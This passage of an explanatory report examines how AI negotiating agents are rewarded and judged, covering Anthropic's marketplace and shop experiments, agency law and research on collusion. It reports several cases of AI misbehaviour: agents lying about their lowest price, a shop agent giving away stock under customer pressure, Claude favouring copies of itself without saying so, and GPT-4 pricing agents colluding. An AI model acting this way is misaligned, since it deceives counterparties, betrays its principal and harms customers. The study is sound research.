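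The largest improvement came in haggling over Amazon products, where the floor didn't apply. Against the practice partner, the agent trained with the floor kept 0.80 of the surplus in completed deals, compared with 0.47 for the other agent. The researchers suggest that a willingness to refuse deals carried over from the multi-item tasks and led the agent to open with lower offers. A lucky training run could also explain the result, and against GPT-5.4 the advantage almost vanished, at 0.01 compared with −0.02.

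Despite the paper's title, its agent rarely walked away. Against GPT-5.4 it did so in at most 4 per cent of negotiations, and most of its other failures came from repeating the same proposal until the program ended the talks. Both kinds of failure earn a reward of 0, so the agent had no reason to prefer walking away to repeating itself.

### A reward centred on a reference deal

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, an August 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, uses a gentler correction in its training method, SocialRL. The method has no floor, but it reduces the reward for deals that are poor by the standards of the particular negotiation.

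For each scenario and each side, the program computes a reference value m. In the item and camping games, it looks for deals that are Pareto-efficient and also envy-free, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's bundle. The best score that a side can get in such a deal is its m. For job contracts, m comes from the deal with the highest minimum, as under the maximin rule. If z is the agent's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

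[σ((z − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)] / [σ((1 − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and T = 0.2. The function σ traces an S-shaped curve. The subtraction and division make the reward run from 0 to 1, and it rises most steeply where z equals m.

In the item example, (7, 6) is the only efficient deal without envy, so m is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B.

| Deal (A, B) | A's score | A's reward | B's score | B's reward |
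|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| (7, 6) | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| (10, 3) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

Under this reward, any deal worth something still scores higher than no deal, so an agent has no incentive to refuse a gain outright. The researchers point out that the reward leaves the ranking of outcomes within a scenario unchanged. But that holds only when outcomes are certain, and bargaining involves risk. Suppose A's agent can have (4, 9) now or hold out for (7, 6). On the raw scores, holding out is worthwhile if it works more than 57 per cent of the time. Under the centred reward, about 33 per cent is enough. If the real chance is 40 per cent, the agent holds out and its principal averages 2.8 points instead of 4.

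That extra push may help a model that gives in too easily. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.58 to 0.66 in the item game, from 0.48 to 0.50 in the camping game and from 0.48 to 0.59 on job contracts. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the centring contributed.

For price haggling, SocialRL sets a minimum reward of zero, so a buyer that pays more than its limit scores the same as one that walks away. In one of its two price tasks, a worthwhile price always exists, so an agent trained on that task never encounters a case where it should walk away and may not learn to recognise one.

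### Floors set too high

A floor above the principal's real outside option makes the agent refuse deals that would have helped both sides. In the item game, failing to agree is worth 0, so any floor above 0 is too high in this sense, including the 0.4 floor in *The Art of Saying No*. Such a floor can still benefit the principal if the other side gives way, as a tough delegate can.

The cost appears when the other side can't or won't give way. The researchers took their trained agent's deals with the practice partner and counted how many would have passed other floors. Averaged over the three multi-item tasks, 79 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal that passed a floor of 0.2, with an average share of 0.66. Only 53 per cent passed a floor of 0.6, with an average share of 0.75. Multiplying these out, the stricter filter cuts the principal's average from 0.52 to 0.40. (An agent actually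 trained at 0.6 might have won better terms, so this exaggerates the loss.)

A floor does more harm when both agents have one. If both agents in the item example insist on 0.7, they need 14 points between them, but the best total is 13, so they can't agree on anything. In the camping game, the two sides bargain over nine packages, which are worth 3 to 5 points each and 36 in all to each side. The best possible combined total is 42. Two agents with floors of 0.6 would need 43.2, so their negotiations would always fail. In price haggling, the same happens whenever both floors are above half the surplus. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the trained agent always faced an opponent without a floor.

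### Who supplies the floor

A developer who uses the same fraction in every negotiation will set it too high for some principals and too low for others. The reference deals in SocialRL adapt to the scenario, but computing them requires both sides' private values, so they are available only in simulation. They also measure what would be fair, not what the principal could get elsewhere.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) sets the floor at the agent's BATNA, b, which is stated in each scenario of a five-issue negotiation, on a scale where the best deal is worth 100. A deal worth U earns U/50 if U is at least b, and 0 otherwise. The floor is in the right place, but walking away has the wrong value. If b is 40, a deal worth 40 earns 0.8 and no deal earns 0, although the principal would be equally well off. Given a choice between a certain 41 and an even chance of 80 or no deal, the agent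 takes the 41, because it earns 0.82 rather than an average of 0.80. The principal would average 60 by taking the chance, since it still has 40 if there is no deal. The formula therefore includes a large bonus for closing. It also gives deals below the floor the same reward as a refusal, the fault Bergemann and colleagues diagnosed.

Rewarding U − b for every deal, even when that is negative, and 0 for no deal would remove both problems. A small margin on top may be reasonable. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, counts a deal as worthwhile only if it strictly improves on each party's BATNA, since an indifferent party may prefer to leave because of risk, effort or reputation.

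The principal is best placed to supply b, since it knows what other offers it has. A trainer can vary b between practice negotiations and state it in the agent's instructions, much as Bergemann and colleagues do with price limits, so that the agent learns to use whatever number it receives. Bergemann and colleagues also separate offers from talk, which lets a program block any acceptance below b. This prevents losses but doesn't teach the agent to bargain for more than b.

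An outside option can change during the talks, for example when another buyer drops out, so the principal has to be able to revise the value it places on walking away. The principal may also be tempted to inflate that value. If both principals do so, their agents can miss a worthwhile trade, as when both sides overstate their outside options under Nash's rule.

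## Agents trading for real people: Anthropic's marketplace experiments

In the experiments described so far, the agents received their principals' values as numbers. Outside a simulation, someone has to find out those values, and a seller may never have worked out the lowest price they would accept. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran two markets for its staff in which Claude agents traded people's real belongings and had to learn what those people wanted from a short conversation. The agents were general-purpose models, and Anthropic gave them no bargaining reward.

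### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market in December 2025 among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

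The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program called on them in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary sentences. They never consulted the people they represented, and Anthropic says no one should deploy such agents that way in the real world.

Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants compared the results of all four markets in a survey. Anthropic then revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants met to exchange the goods. Agents in that market closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

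The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered, traded with colleagues and started with the company's money. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* adds that they were technologically sophisticated and that nobody was trying to cheat them. Anthropic was also testing its own models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how two agents compare under these conditions than about how well either would serve an ordinary customer facing a company's agent.

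### What a stronger model was worth

The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
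| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates are based on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. The differences are substantial given the median price of $12 and the average of about $20. Anthropic cautions that it assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the estimates may overstate Opus agents' skill at haggling if those agents were better at finding promising trades.

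In one example, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The joint surplus was the same in both sales, but in the second the buyer paid a colleague $27 more. The buyer's agent in the $65 sale was also Opus, and it announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100, its principal's whole budget. The stronger model made the same mistake as the untrained buyers in the haggling experiments.

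When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, which was $2.45. The two averages cover different sets of goods, so part of the gap probably comes from what was being sold.

If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. Suppose Opus costs each side $1 more per deal. Each person gains by paying for it, whatever the other side uses, but if both pay, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the choice between own-payoff and joint-surplus agents. The calculation assumes that the two price effects add up, as Anthropic's estimate does, and leaves out any value from extra deals.

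Most of the extra deals must have been purchases, so their benefit is less clear than it seems when the average person in the real market took part in only about 5.4 deals. Each person listed about eight items, so a 6.6-point rise in the chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale. A purchase helps the principal only if the principal wants the item, and one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

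It is also unclear how much new trade the stronger model created. The four markets closed 782 deals, so the other three averaged 199 each, slightly more than the real one. Unless the second all-Opus market was much busier than the first, the mixed markets closed at least as many deals as the real one. Some of the Opus users' extra deals may therefore have come at the expense of people with Haiku, whose agents competed for the same goods.

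### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a tough agent, including one who told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Another wanted his to seem nice, because he would be trading with coworkers and hoped to help them take up new hobbies. A higher price would not necessarily have been a better result for him, and an agent rewarded only for his financial gain would have gone against his wishes.

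Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the price difference fell to about $1, which is not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, and aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but chance could easily explain both differences.

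Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence on models is stronger than the evidence on instructions, because Anthropic assigned models at random while people chose their own instructions. People who asked for hard bargaining may also have owned different things and had different ideas about what they were worth. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects performance.

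### Why satisfied customers are weak evidence

Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Across the two mixed markets, 28 of the people surveyed had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the set of things their Opus agent bought and sold above the Haiku agent's set, and 11 did the reverse. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

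The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because a survey of 28 people could easily miss a real preference. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 61 per cent of all people prefer the stronger model's results, as in this sample, a group of 28 would reach 20 only about one time in six.

People may also have had good reason to rank the Haiku set higher. The stronger model was worth about $2.50 a deal, or roughly $14 to someone who made five or six deals, and a person could reasonably give that up for a lamp they liked better. The participants could also compare prices because they had seen the results of all four markets, whereas a real customer sees only one result.

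This makes customer satisfaction a poor reward for training a negotiator. In the price example, suppose one agent sells the good for 90 and another sells it for 70, and the seller doesn't know how much the buyer would have paid. If the seller rates both agents 6 out of 7 for satisfaction, they earn the same reward, although one gained 30 for the seller and the other only 10. Training on that reward then doesn't encourage the agent to hold out for 90.

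The agent would instead learn whatever raises ratings. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that people weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service, and saved effort may be a large part of the reason. But if people can see how quickly an agent sold their bike but not what the buyer would have paid, rewarding satisfaction in effect rewards closing quickly. An agent could also raise its rating by telling the seller in advance that such goods rarely sell for more than 65, or by giving a flattering account of the talks afterwards. Project Deal did not test for either.

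Collecting more ratings would reduce only random error. If people prefer the better result 61 per cent of the time, thousands of comparisons will show which agent is better. But if they lack the relevant information, they will all make the same mistake, and more ratings won't correct it. The people who judged negotiations for Oh and colleagues could at least compare two transcripts.

Anthropic's analysis of aggressive sellers uses a better measure, which is how much of the range between the seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured. If the minimum is $20, the asking price is $40 and the item sells for $35, the agent captured 75 per cent. Since people state both prices before the bargaining starts, a favourable report afterwards cannot raise the score. But the measure depends heavily on the asking price. If the seller had asked for $60, the same sale would score 37.5 per cent. A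 developer would do better to set the upper end of the range independently, or to repeat the negotiation with different agents and compare the prices, as Anthropic did. The score must also count failed sales.

### What the agents did not know about their principals

The agent bought the duplicate snowboard because it lacked information, and it could have made the same mistake while getting an excellent price. Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), studied this problem more directly. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. After each person had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, a Claude agent traded on their behalf. The aim was for everybody to go home with a book they would enjoy.

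This time Anthropic could judge the agents without relying on how satisfied people felt. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one the agent had inferred from the chat. The two agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

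An agent this uncertain will make many trades that its principal would have refused. Suppose two agents agree to exchange books, each believing that its own principal prefers the other book. If each is right 61 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both people gain in 37 per cent of exchanges. In 48 per cent one person gains and the other loses, and in 15 per cent both would have been happier keeping the book they had. By the agents' own reckoning, every one of these exchanges is a success. (Agents may do better than this in practice if they trade mainly when the difference between two books is obvious.)

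Anthropic found that the agents traded well once trading began. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their participants. The item example shows why good bargaining can't make up for missing information. Suppose a hurried interview leaves A's agent believing that the book is worth nothing to A and that each hat and each ball is worth 2. The deal with the highest apparent total then gives A the three balls and B everything else, which appears to be worth 6 to A and 7 to B. This deal also has the highest apparent Nash product. In fact the balls are worthless to A, so the true total is 7, not 13. A timid agent that knew A's values and settled for the book alone would have served A better.

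Every reward in the first section has this weakness, because each is computed from the parties' values. The principal would tell the truth about those values if the agent asked the right questions, so the problem is different from lying. The training methods described earlier would not teach an agent to ask those questions, because the reward depends only on what the agent does with the values it is given. To reward good interviewing, a trainer could give a simulated principal hidden values, let the agent question it before bargaining, and compute the reward from the hidden values.

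Developers could also let agents check with their principals before closing a deal. The owner of the snowboard could have rejected a second one in a few seconds. Frequent checks would take up some of the time people hope to save, so an agent might ask only about expensive purchases or when it is unsure. Neither market tested this, and in Project Deal people could not intervene once trading had begun.

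Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because Anthropic varied the instructions itself instead of comparing people who had chosen different ones. However, the participants were again Anthropic employees using Anthropic's models, and people may explain their taste in books more easily than what they want from a job or a house.

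### When the agent talks only to the other side

Agents can also serve their principals badly by being too accommodating to the person they are talking to. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran in 2025 with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. The shop was supposed to make a profit but lost money.

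Customers persuaded the agent to hand out many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic has speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An assistant usually talks to the person it is working for, so pleasing that person also serves the principal. In a shop, the person asking for a discount is the counterparty, and the owner, who pays for it, is absent from the conversation. If training taught the agent to weight the customer's wishes more heavily than the owner's profit, the weighted sum in the first section predicts that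 it will keep cutting the price until something stops it.

Excessive helpfulness explains only some of the shop's losses. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15. Selling it would have pleased the customer and made the shop $85, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also priced metal cubes below cost because it had not looked up the purchase price. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on inadequate tools and instructions, and expected stronger prompting to also help with the discounts.

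Anthropic later continued the project with newer models and revised instructions. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that Claude also ran a vending kiosk at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025, starting with a balance of $1,000. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that journalists there talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The customers in both cases were trying to make the agent misbehave, and most shoppers try less hard. But when customers lose nothing by asking for a discount, a shop that gives in to persistent ones is likely to attract more of them.

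The agents in Project Deal may have been less exposed to this problem because they talked to other agents and had their principals' prices in their instructions. Both sides also used Claude models, so they may have been similarly willing to concede. An accommodating agent would be at a greater disadvantage against the hagglers trained to maximize their own surplus, which respond to concessions by asking for more.

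For shopkeeping agents, Anthropic suggests reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions and discourages sales at a loss. This would train the agent to act in the interest of the owner, to whom it owes loyalty under the rules discussed in the next section. But if the trainer measures sound business only by profit, the reward becomes an own-payoff reward. In the haggling experiments, agents trained on that reward also learned to make false claims about their final price.

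## What loyalty to the principal requires in law and in developers' rules

A shop's agent that keeps granting discounts is disloyal to the owner in the everyday sense. Human agents also have a legal duty of loyalty. Lawyers worked out long ago how far an agent may go for one side and what changes when the agent acts for both, and their answers correspond fairly closely to the objectives in the first section. AI developers now write comparable rules for their models.

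### The duty of loyalty and its limits

The standard summary of US agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 8.01 requires an agent to "act loyally for the principal's benefit" in all matters connected with the agency. The agent may not take a secret payment from the other side, act for the other side, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

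The own-payoff reward most closely matches the duty of loyalty, provided that "payoff" covers whatever the principal cares about. One Project Deal participant wanted his agent to be nice to coworkers, so an agent that sold to them cheaply would have been loyal to him. But if an agent for A settles for (4, 9) when it could have had (10, 3), because both deals total 13, it is disloyal unless A agreed to that objective beforehand. An informed principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the duty. Supplying a joint-surplus agent can therefore be proper with such consent, but it is improper if the principal believes they have hired a representative.

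Loyalty does not excuse fraud. A human agent who defrauds the other side is personally liable even if the principal ordered the fraud, and the principal is usually liable too. In training terms, the representative maximises R_A over the deals it can reach without fraud.

The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person, but the official comment on rule 4.1 says that, by the conventions of negotiation, estimates of price and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as such facts. The trained Amazon buyer's false claim about the most it could pay for a cologne is the kind of lie this comment allows. If the buyer had invented a rival seller offering the same bottle for $25, it probably would have broken the rule.

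### Acting for both sides

An agent may act for both parties to a deal only if both consent. It must then deal fairly with each and tell each of them what would reasonably affect their judgment. In the price example, an agent that knows the seller would take 60 and the buyer would pay 100 can't be fully loyal to either. Many US states allow one broker to act for both sides of a house sale with their written consent, but forbid the broker to reveal either side's price limit without permission. Such a broker can still bring about the sale but can't press for 90 or for 70. The joint-surplus reward has the same gap, since it is 40 at any price. (A commission paid only on completion adds a bonus for closing, with the problems already described.)

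A mediator represents nobody and needs a standard for treating the parties evenly, so the Nash product or the maximin rule is a better match. The match is imperfect because most mediators help people find their own agreement rather than choosing one for them. A platform whose software proposes terms to both sides is a closer match.

| Role | Acts for | Nearest objective | Aim in the price example |
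|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's representative | One side | Own payoff, without fraud | The highest price the buyer will accept |
| Dual agent | Both sides, with their consent | Joint surplus | A sale at any price from 60 to 100 |
| Mediator | Neither side | Nash product or maximin | A sale at 80 |

### Software has no duties of its own

These duties bind people and organisations. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Statutes in nearly every US state let programs form a contract between their users even if no human has reviewed the terms, so a user may have to honour a bad deal that a program made.

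The user may also have to pay for a program's false statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

This arrangement protects the counterparty better than the principal. A principal betrayed by a human broker can sue the broker and often recover the commission, but one whose program conceded too much has no disloyal agent to sue and must instead find a promise that the developer or service provider broke. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, in *AI Agents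 and the Law* (2025), find that computer scientists have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its user wants, but much less about loyalty and the third parties the agent deals with.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic first published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-purpose models. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests Claude should merely take into account. For example, if Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent working for another, that agent is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude. Claude should treat that agent's instructions as information. It should be courteous if the other agent shows basic courtesy, and may become suspicious if the other agent acts with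 ill intent.

Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests". This resembles a representative's position in law, except that Claude's rule on honesty is stricter. Anthropic makes no exception for bluffs about price, and it generally ranks honesty and other ethical conduct above helpfulness to the principal. On a plain reading of these rules, Claude may say "I can go no higher" only when it is true.

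Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. In the bread negotiation, for example, the Claude Opus 4.7 seller misstated its minimum price.

Being considerate is harder to turn into a reward, because Anthropic doesn't quantify it and leaves it to Claude's judgment. It could mean not exploiting the other party's confusion or desperation, or giving them things the principal has no use for. It can't mean weighting both parties' gains equally, as a joint-surplus reward does, because that would amount to representing both sides.

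The scheme has a gap when a company uses Claude to sell. Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the "users" who talk to it. A customer who haggles with a company's sales agent seems to be a user and so a principal, although in law a shop's agent normally owes the customer no loyalty. Claude would then have both the seller and the buyer as principals. Operators usually rank above users, but users have some entitlements that operators can't override. This may suit customer service, where the company wants its customers helped, but it gives little guidance on how hard to bargain.

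An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, objects that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority in this hierarchy and says little about the consequences for developers and users. If someone used Claude to negotiate a contract with Anthropic, the counterparty would rank above the client. A human lawyer in that position would have to decline the work or obtain informed consent. Anthropic tells Claude not to defer to it blindly and says it will rarely intervene in conversations, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

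OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's formal framework for how models follow instructions and resolve conflicts. The *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. If honesty towards the counterparty is only a default, the principal can switch it off, so the counterparty can rely on that honesty only if a rule the principal can't change requires it.

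OpenAI also warns that a third party can mislead an assistant into pursuing the wrong goal, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to follow the chain of command carefully. In a negotiation, that would protect the principal from a counterparty who hides instructions in an offer, much as Anthropic's rule about other agents' instructions does. Anthropic's passage on negotiation also sets out what the agent owes the other side.

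### Whether models favour their own family

Written rules can't guarantee loyalty if a model has leanings of its own. In research for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for behaviour that resembles one such leaning. Their paper, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings, such as managing a subordinate agent that receives abuse or sharing computing time with a coworker. In none of the settings did agents negotiate for different people.

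Two of the five models, Claude and Gemini, showed more regard for models from their own family. Across settings, Claude showed regard in 48 per cent of cases when the recipient was another Claude model and in 36 per cent otherwise. Gemini's preference came mainly from settings that measured comfort and help for a struggling agent. Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

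The setting closest to bargaining involves two purchasing desks in one department, each run by an agent. The first agent holds the budget of $12,382, which just covers its own six items. The second has no money and needs eight cheaper items costing $1,987 in total. If the first gives up one item, the second can buy everything on its list. Claude gave the second agent the money in 45 per cent of sessions with another Claude and 21 per cent with other models.

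Cassel and colleagues then varied the name shown to Claude separately from the model making the request. Recipients labelled as Claude got the money in 55 per cent of sessions, compared with 21 per cent for recipients labelled as GPT-5.5. The model behind the label made no significant difference.

In one session, Claude adopted a joint-surplus objective because it reasoned that copies of itself ran both desks, so "the right frame is departmental welfare rather than desk-level selfishness". That is defensible when both desks belong to one department. If the two agents worked for a buyer and a seller, the same reasoning would betray whichever principal got a worse deal as a result.

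We can only infer that this would happen in a real negotiation, and other results from the same study give some reason to doubt it. In another setting, two agents shared software testing capacity, and the first agent had no goal beyond doing what the situation called for. GPT-5.5 gave capacity away in 95 per cent of those sessions, but gave money in only 3 per cent of the purchasing sessions, where it had an assigned task. The settings differ in other ways too, but when the researchers told Claude in the capacity setting that it was responsible for its own service, it almost stopped giving capacity away. A firm instruction to represent one side may therefore suppress most of the favouritism.

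If some of the bias remained, the principal might not notice. In the main purchasing experiment, Claude's visible messages never gave the other agent's identity as a reason. When the researchers repeated the all-Claude sessions and requested summaries of the model's reasoning, a judge found that Claude reported being influenced by identity in 10 of 40 sessions. A counterparty could also exploit the bias by calling its agent Claude. A marketplace could prevent both problems by hiding model names from the agents.

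Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. They call this unfair to the customers. It could also be disloyal to the lender, who wants the agent to judge customers by their ability to repay.

### Whether to give the counterparty any weight

Trust is the most practical argument for loyalty to the principal alone. A buyer who tells her agent that she would pay 100 gives it information the seller could use against her. If the agent gives the seller's gain the same weight as hers, it has no reason to prefer a price of 65 to one of 95. A buyer who knows this will say that her limit is 80, and the agent will then turn down worthwhile purchases above 80. People do confide in lawyers, who also have duties to others, but those duties are public and don't include getting the other side a better price. The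 comparison supports published limits on what an agent may do for its principal, not a hidden weight on the other side's gain.

Loyalty also makes an agent easier to hold to account. An agent with a duty to both sides can defend (4, 9), (7, 6) or (10, 3) equally well. But the Project Deal participants hardly noticed which agent had served them better, so giving an agent a single objective doesn't ensure that its principal can tell how well it performed. Someone who knows what the agent was supposed to maximise still has to test it.

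If each side has its own agent, neither agent needs to look after the other's principal. This argument is weaker when the agents are unequal, as they were when Opus bargained with Haiku. But putting weight on the counterparty's gain in an agent's reward is a poor remedy, because it helps a rich counterparty with an excellent agent as readily as a poor one with a bad agent. A principal who loses by this can also switch to a purely selfish agent, which leads back to the prisoner's dilemma between principals. The law mostly protects weaker parties by limiting the deals that can be made. US courts, for instance, can refuse to enforce an unconscionably one-sided contract. A marketplace could set similar limits, or supply both sides with the same agent.

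Hard bargaining also loses deals that could have benefited both sides, which is the better argument for giving the counterparty's interests some weight. Some of these losses occur because an agent represents its principal badly. The toughest agent of 2017 lowered the combined score without raising its own average, so a loyal agent would have bargained differently. The problem is harder when each agent gains by holding out but both sometimes end up with nothing. A small weight on the counterparty's interests won't prevent this, because a seller's agent will still ask for the highest price it can get. The agents can avoid these losses without disloyalty to either principal if both have authorised them to cooperate when the other side does.

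A small weight removes pure waste, such as A's agent keeping the three balls in the item example. The agent can give them up without being disloyal, and Anthropic's request for consideration seems to call for it. The balls might still be useful as a bargaining chip. Under an honesty rule, the agent could openly offer them in exchange for both hats, but it could not pretend, as the 2017 agents did, that its principal wanted them.

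## Joint surplus that comes from people outside the deal

The duties and rules in the previous section mostly concern the principal and the counterparty. Joint surplus, the sum of what these two gain from a deal, also leaves out everyone else. If part of that gain comes at the expense of people outside the deal, the reward encourages the agents to take it. The clearest case is a price agreement between competitors.

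### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and customers buy 12 − p units at a price of p. If the firms compete, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to 0 and customers buy 12 units. Their total surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, is 12 × 12 / 2 = 72.

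Now suppose the firms' agents negotiate a common price p, and both agents are rewarded for the joint surplus. The combined profit is p(12 − p), which is highest at a price of 6.

| | Price | Sellers' profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Agreement | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

Customers lose 54. The firms collect 36 of this from the customers who still buy, and the other 18 goes to no one because people unwilling to pay 6 stop buying. The reward records a gain of 36, although the firms and customers together are 18 worse off.

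The fairer objectives in the first section don't help. If the firms share the sales equally, each gains 18, and the Nash product, the maximin rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule all select that deal. It is also Pareto-efficient and individually rational if we count only the two firms.

An agent rewarded for its own firm's profit has a reason to break the agreement. At a price of 6, each firm sells 3 units and earns 18. If one firm cuts its price to 5.99, it gets all the customers and earns almost 36. The combined profit hardly changes, so an agent rewarded for the total gains nothing by undercutting. A joint-profit reward therefore produces the high price directly, whereas agents rewarded for their own firm's profit need some other reason to maintain it.

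The usual reason is retaliation. Suppose another round follows each one with probability c, and a single price cut ends the cooperation for good. Keeping the price at 6 then earns a firm an expected total of 18/(1 − c), while undercutting earns 36 once. A selfish agent does at least as well by keeping the price high if c is at least one-half.

All the experiments below used agents working for their own profit, so they are evidence that selfish agents can end up colluding, but they don't test a joint-profit reward. The arithmetic above is enough to show what that reward would do.

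### Selfish programs that kept prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete, each rewarded with its own firm's profit. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of estimated current and future profit for each of 15 prices, given the prices both programs had set in the previous period. They chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

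The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 for ordinary competition to 100 per cent for the highest possible joint profit. Over 1,000 sessions at each setting, the average was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the example above, 80 per cent would be a joint profit of 28.8, which the firms could reach at a price of only 3.3, but customers would still lose almost half their surplus.

The programs might have charged high prices only because they had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers also removed the conditions that make retaliation work. When each period's profit counted for only 35 per cent as much as the one before, the figure fell from over 80 to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices, which couldn't retaliate, also priced close to the competitive level. The ordinary programs responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually returned to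 the old price. These results are good evidence of collusion in the economists' sense.

It was less clear that real firms would see it happen, because a typical session needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was a computer. The agents could see past prices and their own notes, but couldn't send messages.

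The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. A shopkeeper could use either wording without intending to collude, but prices ended above the competitive level under both. One version included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the firms' combined profit came close to the maximum. Prices were lower under the other version, which included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

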